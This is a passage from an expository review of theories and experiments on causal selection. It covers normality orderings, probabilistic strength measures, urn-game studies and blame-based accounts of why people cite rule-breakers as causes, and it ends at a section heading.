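The ordering also explains why only some omissions count as causes. Suppose any of a hospital's 100 doctors could have given Billy his medicine, but only one was assigned to treat him, and nobody did. In Halpern and Hitchcock's model, it is more normal for the assigned doctor to treat Billy than for nobody to treat him, and less normal for an unassigned doctor to treat him than for nobody to. So the assigned doctor's failure is a cause of Billy's illness, and the failures of the other 99 are not. This matches what people said about Lauren and Jane and the unoiled machine.

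*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008), an earlier version of this proposal, combined the definition of causation with an existing theory of defaults. It gave each world a numerical rank, so any two worlds were comparable. Halpern and Hitchcock dropped this assumption because some worlds seem neither more nor less normal than each other, for example when each departs from a different kind of norm.

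### Who chooses the ordering

The choice of ordering gives the modeller a lot of power. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller can avoid the conclusion that one event caused another by choosing an ordering in which the actual world is more normal than every possible witness.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people can give reasons for and against a normality ordering. Research on counterfactual thinking has identified the kinds of norm that matter, and the law often supplies the relevant standard. If a seat belt that did not meet the legal standard for strength breaks in a fatal crash, the belt may count as a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, people will blame the circumstances of the accident. A lawyer who claims that a defendant caused some harm has to defend her view of what was normal, and her opponent can attack it. Halpern and Hitchcock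 do not expect such arguments to always single out one correct ordering.

They also respond to the worry that their approach makes causation subjective and dependent on values. They say people should look for objectivity in the equations, which the normality ordering does not change. They think judgments of actual causation assign responsibility after the fact, and that values can legitimately affect these judgments.

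In *Cause without Default*, Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept that norms influence which alternatives people think of, but they oppose including norms in the account of causation itself. One difficulty is that several norms usually apply to an event, and the event can break one while conforming to another.

In Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story, for example, the professor broke the rule and the assistant did something rare. A world in which the assistant takes no pens is more normal than the actual one by frequency and breaks no additional rule. A world in which the professor takes none is more normal by the rule but less normal by frequency. The ordering therefore ranks the assistant as the better cause unless the modeller assumes that the rule outweighs frequency. The modeller can add that assumption and get the right answer, but only because they already know that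 participants named the professor.

So Halpern and Hitchcock's reply works best in settings like a courtroom, where the parties share a standard and can argue about how it applies. To use the normality ordering to predict what people will say, someone must fix it before seeing their answers. Experiments typically do this by stating the norm in the story.

*Following the FAD* tests the Halpern-Pearl definition and two accounts that add normality to it or to a similar definition, one of them Halpern and Hitchcock's. For several variations on a simple scenario, all three failed to match the judgments of people without philosophical training. The paper proposes a repair based on the view that people's causal statements express judgments of responsibility.

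The ordering also cannot rank one cause above another when either would have been enough. Suppose lightning and a match would each have started a fire alone. To show that either one caused the fire, one has to imagine the same world, with no lightning and no match. Because that world is the only witness for both causes, they must have the same grade, however rare or wicked one of them was. If people do rate them differently, the ordering alone cannot explain it.

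### The necessity-sufficiency measure

Icard and colleagues replaced the ordering with probabilities. They assume that someone who wonders whether C caused E imagines many alternative situations, and that C happens in a proportion P(C) of them. What the person then checks depends on the situation:

- If C does not happen, the person checks whether C was necessary. With everything else as it actually was, would E have failed to occur?
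- If C does happen, the person checks whether C was sufficient. If the other factors could have been different, would E still have occurred?

The strength of C as a cause is the share of imagined situations that pass the relevant check:

strength of C = P(C = 0) × necessity + P(C = 1) × sufficiency

Icard and colleagues deliberately treat the other factors differently in the two checks. They take from Woodward the idea that a cause can be fully necessary because of accidents of the situation, but that accidental sufficiency counts for little. People want a sufficient cause to be one that would still have worked if the background had been a little different.

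Now take two independent causes, C and A, which both happened. In a conjunctive structure, E would have failed without C, so the necessity of C is 1. C brings about E only if A is there too, so its sufficiency is P(A). The strength of C is therefore

(1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A) = 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A).

In a disjunctive structure, A would have produced E without C, so the necessity of C is 0. C produces E whether or not A occurs, so its sufficiency is 1, and the strength of C is P(C).

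Suppose, for illustration, that lightning has a base rate of 0.05 and dry leaves a base rate of 0.6. For the right-hand column, suppose also that leaves this dry would have caught fire without lightning.

| Cause | Fire needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning (0.05) | 1 − 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Dry leaves (0.6) | 1 − 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43 | 0.6 |

Lightning is the stronger cause if the fire needs both lightning and dry leaves, and dry leaves are the stronger cause if either is enough. If a fire needs both lightning and oxygen, which has a base rate of practically 1, oxygen would score 0.05 and lightning would score 1. Oxygen is then a very weak cause, whereas the normality ordering excluded it.

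The formulas also give the effect of one cause's normality on the other cause's rating. The conjunctive formula for C's rating can be written as 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)). The rating falls as C becomes more normal, which is abnormal inflation, and rises as A becomes more normal, which is the superseding effect that Kominsky and colleagues found. The disjunctive formula does not contain P(A), so Billy's lack of permission should not affect Suzy's rating in the disjunctive case, as they also found.

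Icard and colleagues compared their measure with several older ones, most of them designed for other purposes. One subtracts the probability of the effect without the cause from its probability with the cause. For the conjunctive fire, this gives lightning 0.6 and dry leaves 0.05. That looks right, but lightning's score is just the base rate of dry leaves, so making lightning rarer would not change it. Another measure, which subtracts the overall probability of the effect from its probability given the cause, does produce abnormal inflation, but it wrongly gives both causes the same score when either is enough to produce the effect. None of the older measures in the comparison captured more than two of the three patterns then known.

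Icard and colleagues interpret P(C) as how readily people imagine C, so that it reflects rules as well as frequencies. Forbidding an act therefore lowers its P(C) even if the act is common. This assumption has some support, since people asked to come up with an alternative to a story tend to mention what is frequent and what is right. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people sample imagined situations in this way, and they note that the formula could be correct even if people do not. Their derivation covers only cases with two causes and one effect. They do not specify which variables to hold fixed when checking necessity in a case like the broken bottle.

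### The experiments on abnormal deflation

The formula P(C) for disjunctive structures predicts abnormal deflation, which no previous work had considered, as far as Icard and colleagues knew. They tested the prediction in two experiments with the kind of story Kominsky and colleagues had used. Earlier participants had rated Suzy, whose behaviour never changed, but the new ones rated Billy, who broke the norm in only some versions.

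The first experiment concerned rules. The researchers recruited 480 people online and kept the 426 who correctly answered questions about who was supposed to do what and how the outcome came about. Each participant read one version of one of four stories, which involved the motion detector, a bridge collapsing, a computer network losing information and a car starting. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome.

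The second experiment had the same design but used unlikely events instead of broken rules, such as a roll of the dice that seldom succeeds. After exclusions it had 370 participants. The average ratings were:

| | Both needed, norm kept | Both needed, norm broken | One enough, norm kept | One enough, norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Frequencies | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

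Both experiments found abnormal inflation when the outcome needed both causes and abnormal deflation when one was enough. Deflation was smaller, under one point on the seven-point scale in each case, but its size did not vary significantly between stories. When one cause was enough, participants rated a person who broke a rule as less of a cause than one who obeyed it, which is hard to explain if high causal ratings are a way of blaming people. Icard and colleagues allow that blame may also matter. Inflation was weaker in the story about the car, which ended well, and they suggest that participants may have been reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good outcome.

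A weakness of the second experiment is that the researchers excluded 110 of the 480 participants, nearly a quarter, for failing the comprehension questions. The exclusions probably reflect the difficulty of following a story with probabilities in it more than anything about the effect, but they mean that the result describes only the people who followed the story.

The measure also predicts that, in a conjunctive structure, making C abnormal raises its rating more when A is abnormal too. If C's normality falls from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, C's strength rises from 0.91 to 0.99 when A's normality is 0.9, but from 0.19 to 0.91 when A's normality is 0.1. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested for this interaction with 1,000 participants for moral norms and 3,000 for norms of proper functioning, and found robust evidence of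 it.

### Correlation across nearby worlds

In 2023 Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas proposed a different measure. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, describe it as the counterfactual effect-size model. It has two steps:

1. **Imagine alternative worlds close to the actual one.** Each root event, meaning one with no causes inside the model, keeps its actual value with probability s. Otherwise one draws it afresh from its base rate. The equations then determine whether the outcome occurs.
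2. **Correlate the cause with the outcome across those worlds.** In simple cases like the fire, the strength of the cause is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated.

The parameter s, for "stability", controls how far the imagined worlds stray from what happened. At s = 0, the model samples every event at its base rate. In 1,000 such worlds for the fire that needs both causes, lightning strikes in 50, the leaves are dry in 600, and there is a fire in 30. Every world with a fire has lightning, and only 20 worlds have lightning without a fire, so the correlation between lightning and fire is about 0.77. Every world with a fire also has dry leaves, but 570 worlds have dry leaves without a fire, so the correlation between dry leaves and fire is about 0.14.

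If either cause is enough, there is a fire in 620 worlds. The leaves are dry in 600 of these and damp in 20, so the correlation with fire is about 0.96 for dry leaves and 0.18 for lightning. The effect-size model therefore ranks the two causes in opposite orders for the two structures, as the necessity-sufficiency measure does. The model needs no separate checks for necessity and sufficiency. A cause that makes a difference in worlds like this one is also likely to be useful to know about in others.

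Researchers need a case with more than two causes to distinguish the models. Quillien and Lucas used a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins by getting at least two coloured balls. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 1 in 20 for the first urn, 10 in 20 for the second and 19 in 20 for the third. Participants watched a player draw three coloured balls and win, then judged how much each draw caused the win.

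Participants rated the draw from the middle urn highest, and their ratings of the other two did not differ significantly. The effect-size model explains the middle urn's higher rating. In most imagined rounds, the low urn gives a plain ball and the high urn a coloured one, so the middle draw decides the game. The player wins about 95% of the time when the middle ball is coloured and about 5% of the time when it is plain. At s = 0, the correlation between the draw and winning is about 0.91 for the middle urn and 0.22 for each of the others.

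The necessity-sufficiency measure does worse on this game. No single draw was necessary, since the other two were enough to win, so the strength of each is its base rate times its sufficiency. In the measure's simplest form, this is about 0.50 for the high urn, 0.48 for the middle one and 0.05 for the low one. This would be abnormal deflation, but people rated the low and high urns about equally.

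The effect-size model also fails to match people's judgments fully, because it ranks the low urn ahead of the high one for any s above 0. At s = 0.5, for example, the correlations are about 0.61 for the middle urn, 0.39 for the low one and 0.23 for the high one. Neither the original participants nor those in a later replication reliably distinguished the low urn from the high one in this way.

### Causes that come in pairs

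Every experiment so far asked about one cause at a time, but people often mention several. Someone might explain a stomachache by saying, "I ate the cake and the pie." Konuk and colleagues asked whether people judge such a pair as a single candidate cause or combine their separate judgments of the two causes.

Both models can also score pairs of causes by treating "A and B" as a single event that happens when both A and B do, then calculating its strength as before. In the three-urn game, this makes the middle and high urns the best pair, because players usually win by getting coloured balls from both. The pair's correlation with winning is about 0.95 at s = 0, higher than that of any single draw.

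Alternatively, people might add or average their ratings of the single draws. They rate the low and high urns about equally, so in that case they should find "low and middle" as good an explanation as "middle and high".

Konuk and colleagues tested this with 356 participants, who rated explanations such as "John won because he drew colored balls from boxes A and B" from 1 to 9. Ratings of single draws matched the earlier results, with the middle urn rated highest. Among the pairs, participants rated "middle and high" significantly above both others, so they were not adding or averaging the single-draw ratings. Across the three pairs, people's average ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect-size model's predictions and 0.80 with the necessity-sufficiency measure's. Averaging the single-draw ratings gave a correlation of −0.65, so it tended to reverse the order of the pairs. With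 only three pairs, these correlations are better evidence of whether a model orders the pairs correctly than of how precisely it fits.

The models failed to predict two results. Participants generally preferred pairs to single draws, perhaps because a pair gives a fuller account of what happened. They also rated "low and middle" above "low and high", though this difference was smaller.

A second experiment, with 311 participants, used two urns of one colour (A and B) and two of another (C and D). A player won by drawing coloured balls from both A and B or from both C and D. In each pair, one urn usually gave a coloured ball and the other rarely did. Participants judged four rounds, two wins and two losses.

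In one winning round, the player drew coloured balls from all four urns. Participants gave same-colour pairs an average rating of 7.02 and mixed-colour pairs 4.90. The models rank pairs only by how strongly winning depends on them, and the effect-size model wrongly ranked the mixed pair A and C above the same-colour pair A and B. Its correlation with the average ratings was 0.45, and the necessity-sufficiency measure's was −0.18. People seem to group causes by the route through which they worked, which a correlation with the final outcome does not capture.

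In the other winning round, only A, B and D gave coloured balls, so D contributed nothing. Of the 311 participants, 260 gave "A and B" the highest possible rating. Adding D to an explanation lowered its rating, so people do not always prefer longer explanations. The drop was larger than the models predicted.

The models predicted people's judgments worst in the losing rounds. When the player drew only white balls, which did not count towards a win, the effect-size model's predictions had a correlation of −0.38 with the average ratings, and the necessity-sufficiency measure's had a correlation of −0.42. Under the rules, the player loses if each colour has at least one white ball. People rated the draws as if losing required a white ball from every urn, and so favoured the urns that seldom gave one. Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard had already found a similar problem in a study of colliding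 billiard balls. Simply reversing the rule did not explain judgments about an outcome that failed to happen because both of its required causes were missing.

Konuk and colleagues suggest that this is how people understand negated plurals. "The boys didn't do their homework" suggests none of them did, although it is strictly true if even one boy didn't. They added a parameter for how often people treat losing this way. At its best value, 0.77, it raised the two correlations for the all-white round to 0.82 and 0.87.

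That is a large improvement, but the researchers included the losing rounds for exploration, did not preregister the study and fitted the new parameter to the same ratings it was meant to explain. The older parameter, s, also does not seem to describe a stable habit of thought. Its best value for the effect-size model was 0.89 in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second, although both were games with urns. If s can change that much between games, someone using the model has to choose how far the imagined worlds may differ from the actual one, much as Halpern and Hitchcock's modeller has to choose what counts as normal.

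## The view that people cite whoever they hold responsible

The formal models treat a broken rule much like a rare event. Both make an act less normal, so people more readily imagine the world without it. In another group of theories, the rule matters more directly, because people hold rule-breakers responsible. When people say that Professor Smith caused the shortage of pens, they may mostly mean that it was his fault.

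Researchers disagree about why people cite whoever they hold responsible. The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people try to answer a factual question, but that their wish to blame someone biases the answer. The philosophers Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose see no bias, because they think "X caused the harm" ordinarily means something close to "X is responsible for it". Samland and Waldmann think that "cause" has a purely factual sense, but that participants often take the experimenter to be asking who is accountable.

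### The wish to blame

Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, proposed that people's judgments about who caused a harm and whom to blame for it influence each other. Psychologists had assumed that people decide who caused a harm before deciding whom to blame. Alicke drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who had observed that people sometimes call someone the cause to put a "stain" on them as the wrongdoer.

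In Alicke's first experiment, 174 students read about John, who was driving at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone when he hit another car at an intersection and injured its driver. Half read that John was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half that he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also included one other contributing cause, which was oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or the other driver ignoring a stop sign. Students completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was", then rated John's causal role and his responsibility from 0 to 10.

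| | Hiding a present | Hiding cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Named John as the primary cause | 43 of 87 | 69 of 87 |
| Average rating of John as a cause | 5.70 | 6.50 |
| Average rating of John's responsibility | 6.10 | 6.98 |

John's motive did not affect his speed or the crash, so the accident depended equally on his speeding in both versions. The motive mattered a good deal when students had to name a single cause, but it changed the ratings by less than a point. A defender of the normality view could reply that hiding cocaine is itself a violation, which makes John's errand less normal and easier to imagine not happening. Because the worse motive was also less normal, this experiment cannot separate the effect of blame from that of abnormality.

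Another of Alicke's experiments lets us compare the effects of blame and of the causal facts. In it, 382 students read about Jack Starn, whose business partner came to dinner, ate food containing a poisonous dye and died. Starn had either poisoned him on purpose to gain control of the business or picked up the wrong jar after drinking too much. Alicke also varied whether the poison was necessary for the death and whether it was sufficient. Alicke scored Starn's causal role as the rating for Starn's act minus the average rating of three other candidate causes, such as the partner's liver disorder.

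Starn's rating as a cause was 4.98 when the poison was necessary and −0.95 when it was not. It was 4.33 when the poison was sufficient and 0.15 when it was not. His intention had a much smaller effect, with ratings of 2.75 when he intended murder and 1.94 when he was careless. Students also rated the partner's own chronic illness as more of a cause when it was alcoholism (5.69) than when it was diabetes (5.06). If these smaller differences reflect bias, the students' judgments still mostly followed the causal facts.

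A third experiment is harder to interpret. A man named Robert missed a concert after four mishaps that each delayed him by the same amount. Only one was his own fault, such as a police stop for speeding. When 290 students listed ways Robert could have made it to the concert, they mentioned the blameworthy mishap most often in every version of the story. But Alicke asked them how events could have gone differently, not what caused Robert to miss the concert. Hitchcock and Knobe also say that people readily imagine wrongful acts not happening, so both theories predict this result.

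### The culpable control model

Alicke, Rose and Bloom, in *Causation, Norm Violation and Culpable Control*, explain how such a bias could work. According to their culpable control model, people who judge a harmful act try to estimate how much control the person who did it had. They consider whether the person acted on purpose, whether the act brought about the harm, and whether the harm came about as the person foresaw. At the same time, they react spontaneously to the person, the act and the outcome. If the reaction is strongly negative, they want to blame the person and interpret the evidence to justify it. For example, they may exaggerate how much the act contributed to the harm, or require less control than usual before they assign blame.

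On this model, even a very prejudiced observer is unlikely to blame someone who had no causal connection to the harm. Alicke and colleagues also accept that norm violations are enough to explain which causes people cite when no human agent is involved, or when nobody did or suffered anything bad. They disagree with Hitchcock and Knobe about harmful conduct, where they think people are less concerned with finding something to fix than with judging character.

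In one experiment, Alicke and colleagues varied the character of a victim. A homeowner named Turnbull hears a noise in his house, takes out his licensed gun and kills a man named Poole. In one version, Poole is a physician whom Turnbull's wife had asked to feed the cat, though Turnbull did not know this. In the other, Poole is an ex-convict who has smashed a window with a baseball bat and is heading for the daughter's bedroom. Participants rated from 0 to 9 how far Turnbull caused the death. The average was 8.4 when he shot the physician and 6.6 when he shot the ex-convict. The difference nearly disappeared, at 5.1 against 4.8, when participants also read that Poole had suffered a fatal brain aneurysm at almost the same moment as the bullet struck. The researchers had expected this, because they think that blame has little influence when the facts leave no doubt.

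They also collected ratings of blame. Once their analysis took these into account, the victim's character no longer predicted the causal ratings, and they concluded that blame had influenced the causal judgment. But participants gave both ratings in the same study, so the statistics show that the two are correlated but not which judgment came first. *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2009) tested whether causality, controllability or foreseeability predicted blame, and found that only ratings of causal impact did. That result fits the traditional view, in which people judge cause first and then blame, just as well.

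The two versions of the shooting also differ in more than how likeable the victim is. The ex-convict broke into the house and would not have died if he had stayed out. The superseding effect that Kominsky and colleagues found should therefore lower Turnbull's rating, because someone else's violation was also necessary for the outcome. This explanation does not require participants to want to blame anyone.

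A second experiment set good and bad conduct against conformity. Students on one floor of a dormitory get hold of a biology exam in advance. The class grades on a curve, and John Granger, who lives on that floor, comes 20th and receives the last A. The student in 21st place gets a B and narrowly misses the average she needs for medical school. Granger either cheats or doesn't, and he either goes along with the others on his floor or acts alone. These are the average ratings of Granger as the cause of her misfortune, from 0 to 9:

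| | Did as the others did | Acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Granger cheated | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Granger did not cheat | 4.12 | 2.62 |

Alicke and colleagues argue that the norm view should predict higher causal ratings for whoever departs from the group. However, the cheater's rating hardly changed, and the honest student's fell. They conclude that people care whether an act is good or bad, and that unusual behaviour raises or lowers a causal rating depending on how people evaluate it. They acknowledge that the lone honest student was still following a general norm against cheating, but say that participants rewarded his integrity rather than his conformity to that norm.

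Another possible explanation of the table also relies on counterfactuals. If the cheating Granger had not cheated, he would probably have scored lower, and the other student might have had his A. If the honest Granger had cheated, he would presumably have scored at least as well and she would still have had a B, so his honesty made no difference to her grade. When everyone else on the floor cheated, their cheating was also an obvious rival cause, which may be why his rating was lowest in that version.

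The same researchers also tested a story that Hitchcock and Knobe had used against the blame view. In it, a doctor approves a drug that the hospital has banned, and the patient recovers. On a scale from 1 to 21, participants rated the doctor's causal role at 14.24 when the patient recovered and 17.07 when the patient died. For a doctor who obeyed the policy and refused the drug, the ratings were 11.89 and 10.02. Alicke and colleagues point out that Hitchcock and Knobe's theory concerns only whether the act broke a norm, so it does not explain why the patient's death raised the rating of the doctor who broke the rule. The two doctors are harder to compare with each other, because one gave a drug and the other withheld it.

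They also repeated the pen experiment with 265 people and asked them to explain their ratings. About two thirds of the explanations named the professor as the cause, and all but one of these gave his blameworthy behaviour as the reason. Nobody mentioned a norm violation, but few people outside universities use that term, and someone who thinks the professor broke a rule would naturally say that he did something wrong.

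### Responsibility as part of what "caused" means

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) argue in *Two Types of Typicality* that people who call a rule-breaker the cause are using the word correctly, because its ordinary sense is partly about who is responsible. On this account, asking why responsibility affects judgments of who caused a harm is a little like asking why marriage affects judgments of who is a bachelor.

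Whether people are biased matters in court, for example, where a jury may have to decide what caused an injury before it decides on liability. If Alicke is right, jurors who dislike the defendant may overstate how much the defendant's conduct contributed. Sytsma and colleagues' view implies instead that the jurors may be answering the question as they understand it, so a court that wants a purely factual answer should ask a different question.

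The two accounts also differ on what should affect causal ratings. On the culpable control model, almost any source of dislike can affect them, including the race of the person judged. On the responsibility account, only factors that people think bear on responsibility can. John's reason for speeding might be one. It is harder to see how Turnbull could be more responsible for a death because his victim turned out to be a physician, since he knew nothing about the man he shot. If the difference in ratings in that case came from the victim's character and not from the break-in, it would favour the culpable control model.

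Sytsma and colleagues tested their responsibility account by separating two statistical norms, what people in general usually do and what the particular person usually does. On Hitchcock and Knobe's theory, an act that departs from either norm should seem more of a cause. The responsibility account gives no reason to expect this. Someone who regularly does a harmful thing has had more chances to notice the harm and stop, so if anything the habit should make them seem more responsible.

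The experiments went against Hitchcock and Knobe's theory. Livengood and Rose report that how common the behaviour was in the population made no difference to causal ratings. Participants were more inclined to call an act a cause if it was typical of the person, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. This resembles Kahneman and Miller's finding that most people expected harsher criticism for a man who often picked up hitchhikers than for one who rarely did.

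Icard and colleagues, by contrast, found that people did judge improbable events to be more causal when the outcome needed both causes. The findings may conflict because Icard and colleagues used stories about chance events, such as an unlikely roll of the dice, whereas Sytsma and colleagues varied what people do. The responsibility account does not obviously apply to dice, since nobody is responsible for how they land, and Sytsma and colleagues presented it as an account of causal statements about agents. It could therefore be right about agents while something else explains judgments about dice, but there would then be two explanations for what looks like one pattern.

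The account may also extend to machines. Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, and people tend to say that the red wire caused the short circuit. In the six studies reported in *Crossed Wires*, participants ascribed responsibility and even blame to the part that was not doing what it was supposed to do, although a wire seems an unlikely thing to hold responsible. They seemed to use these words in a broadly normative sense, without implying that the wire had behaved immorally.

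This defends the responsibility account but makes it less distinct. If calling a wire responsible means only that it was out of place when things went wrong, then saying that people cite whatever is responsible is close to saying that they cite whatever violates a norm. The two claims can be told apart mainly in cases where responsibility and abnormality differ, as they do with habitual behaviour. *The Responsibility Account* (Sytsma 2021) therefore compares the rival explanations by their scope, meaning the situations in which they predict the effect, the kinds of judgment it should influence and the range of norms that should produce it.

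### An ambiguous question

Samland and Waldmann agree that responsibility affects participants' answers, but they attribute the effect to an ambiguity in the experimenter's question. "Did Professor Smith cause the problem?" can mean "Did his taking a pen help to bring it about?" or "Is he accountable for it?" The answer to the first question is obvious, since the professor and the assistant each took a pen, so participants may assume that the experimenter means the second.

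If so, the norm effect should shrink or vanish when the question leaves less room for the second reading. Samland and Waldmann reported such results in 2014. *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences* (2016) compared their explanation with the two main alternatives in five experiments. If people exaggerate a rule-breaker's contribution, as Alicke thinks, they should also estimate that the rule-breaker's act has more power to produce the effect. If norms affect only which counterfactuals people consider, those estimates should stay the same and only the choice of a cause should change. If people are judging accountability, their choice should also depend on anything that would excuse the agent, such as not knowing about the rule. Samland and Waldmann concluded that their results favoured the accountability explanation.

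In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, participants learned about the causes by seeing a series of cases one at a time, which emphasizes how the causes work more than a story about who did what. Under these conditions, the norm no longer influenced their causal judgments.

However, the learning task may change more than the meaning of the question. Someone who has watched many cases can judge well how strongly one kind of event tends to produce another, but that is a question about causes in general. Hitchcock and Knobe's theory is about which of the actual causes of a single event people pick out. They could accept that a rule against taking pens does not change how fast pens run out, and still expect the rule to affect which person comes to mind as the cause on a particular Monday.

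Clarifying the question also cannot settle the disagreement with Sytsma and colleagues. Suppose people stop citing the rule-breaker once they understand that the question is only about the mechanism. Samland and Waldmann would say that the clarification brought out the causal meaning of "cause", while Sytsma and colleagues could say that it replaced the word's ordinary meaning with a technical one. Both groups expect participants to treat the usual question as partly about accountability, but they disagree about whether that is a misreading. The answer depends on how people use "cause" outside experiments as well as on how they respond to instructions.

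Abnormal deflation is still a problem for all three accounts, because a rule-breaker is presumably no easier to excuse when one person is enough to set off the alarm.

### Deliberate acts in a chain of events

The competing causes so far have mostly acted side by side, but in many cases one cause leads to the next, and people have to decide how far back to go. Hart and Honoré thought that people tend to stop at a free and deliberate human act. If a man dies of poison, people trace the death back through the poison to the person who put it in his food, and they usually don't go on to blame the shop that sold it.

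This is why B, who pours petrol on the dying flames, replaces A, who dropped the cigarette, as the cause. Hart and Honoré require the intervening act to be voluntary. If B had thought the petrol was water, his act would not have broken the causal connection between A's cigarette and the burnt forest in the same way.

The psychologists Denis Hilton, John McClure and Robbie Sutton later tested the idea with stories about chains of events. Participants preferred to explain an outcome by a deliberate act rather than by a physical event in the chain, and they tended to trace the outcome back to that act and no further. Differences in how probable each event made the outcome did not account for the preference. This is hard to explain by frequencies alone, but it fits the responsibility theories well, because a person who meant the harm is the obvious one to hold responsible.

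Deliberate acts might also stand out, regardless of blame, because people who intend a result will change their methods if the first one fails, as the psychologist Fritz Heider pointed out in 1958. A poisoner who can't get arsenic may use something else, but if a falling branch misses someone, there is no second attempt. An intended act would therefore have led to the outcome in a wide range of circumstances, which is close to the reliable sufficiency that Kominsky and colleagues think people look for in a cause. This explanation should apply to good outcomes as much as bad ones.

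Alicke's study of causal chains suggests that people do sometimes look past a deliberate act. In one of its stories, someone tells a woman called Hilary about some jewellery. Hilary gets a job at the house, tries to steal the jewellery, and the owner ends up being knocked down the stairs. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far the person who told Hilary was the cause of each event:

| Event | Informant had a good motive | Informant had a bad motive |
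|---|---|---|
| Hilary tries to steal the jewellery | 3.14 | 7.42 |
| The owner falls down the stairs | 0.86 | 3.21 |

Hilary freely chose to steal, so Hart and Honoré's principle suggests that people will trace the theft back to her and no further. They mostly did when the informant meant well. When the informant had a bad motive, they rated the informant as very much a cause of the attempted theft, but much less a cause of the fall that followed. The lower rating for the fall could reflect Hilary's intervention or the fall's greater distance from the informant's act.

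Alicke asked whether people follow a causal chain further when the person who started it is culpable. In all four of his stories, characters who started the chain with a bad motive received higher causal ratings for every later event than characters with a good motive. Because the ratings already differed at the first event, he could say only that culpability raised the ratings all along the chain.

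In the reverse case, someone intends harm, but it comes about in a different way than planned. Alicke and Rose, in *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance*, distinguish six ways a harmful plan can go awry and argue that the culpable control model helps to predict how observers will judge the planner. In such cases it is clear whom observers want to blame, but the facts do not fully support the causal claim that would justify the blame.

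### Measuring a share of responsibility

Responsibility can also mean how much a person contributed to an outcome, without any suggestion of fault. In 2004 Halpern and the computer scientist Hana Chockler proposed a formula for it, which Livengood and Rose explain. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of changes one would have to make to the situation before the outcome depended on that cause. If the outcome already depends on it, k is 0 and the degree is 1. The more changes it would take, the smaller the degree becomes.

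When eleven people vote between two candidates and the winner gets six votes, the result depends on each of those six, because switching any one would reverse it. No other vote has to change first, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single voter could have changed the result. One voter would become decisive only if five of the other ten switched, which would make the vote 6 to 5. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

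The six degrees in the close vote add up to 6, so the formula does not divide a fixed total among the voters. The formula also distinguishes cases that a yes-or-no definition of causation treats alike. In the pilot study with thirteen votes, Greg's degree is 1 when his candidate wins by six to five and 1/4 when the candidate wins by ten to two, since three other votes would have to switch before his vote mattered. This difference at least matches the finding that participants judged the two elections differently.

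Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested the formula with a game in which each member of a team briefly saw a complicated drawing and estimated how many triangles it contained. In some rounds the team won only if every player's answer was close enough, and in others it needed only one such answer. Players then saw everyone's answers and rated how responsible each person was for the win or loss. According to Livengood and Rose, the formula fitted the ratings of 52 of the 69 participants better than either of two rival models. A later version by Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan did better still by also taking into account how important a player's contribution seemed before anyone had answered.

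But the formula does not explain why people cite some causes and not others. When a fire needs both lightning and dry leaves, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and when either is enough, each has a degree of 1/2. Making lightning rarer changes neither figure. The professor and the assistant who took the last pens also have the same degree, because the formula does not include the rule that only one of them broke.

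Chockler and Halpern separately defined an agent's "degree of blame" as the degree of responsibility that the agent could have expected to have, given their beliefs. Suppose that ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame takes into account what agents know, but not their duties. If any of 100 hospital doctors could have treated Billy and none did, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 for his illness, even though treating him was only one doctor's job.

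People's judgments of responsibility seem to depend on both a person's causal role in the outcome and what the person's action reveals about their character. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. On this view, causal judgments help to produce judgments of responsibility, which is the opposite of the order Alicke proposes.

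## The view that people cite what is useful to the listener

David Lewis left causal selection out of the counterfactual theory of causation he published in 1973. He wrote that people single out one cause and call the rest mere conditions, but that he had nothing to say about these "principles of invidious discrimination". Woodward explains that many philosophers shared this attitude because they thought selection had little principle behind it and reflected the concerns of particular audiences.

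An example from N. R. Hanson (1958) seems to support this view. If someone dies in a road accident, a physician might give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the bend. The cause cited seems to depend more on the speaker than on the accident.

But the choice may vary systematically, because different audiences have different uses for the answer. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) ask readers to imagine the physician writing for police who must decide whether to open a criminal case, and the carriage-builder talking to the engineers who will design the next model. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, a list of injuries would not help the court, even though she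 is a physician. On this view, people cite the cause that is most useful to the listener, and a theory can try to spell out what makes a cause useful.

### The gardener and the Queen

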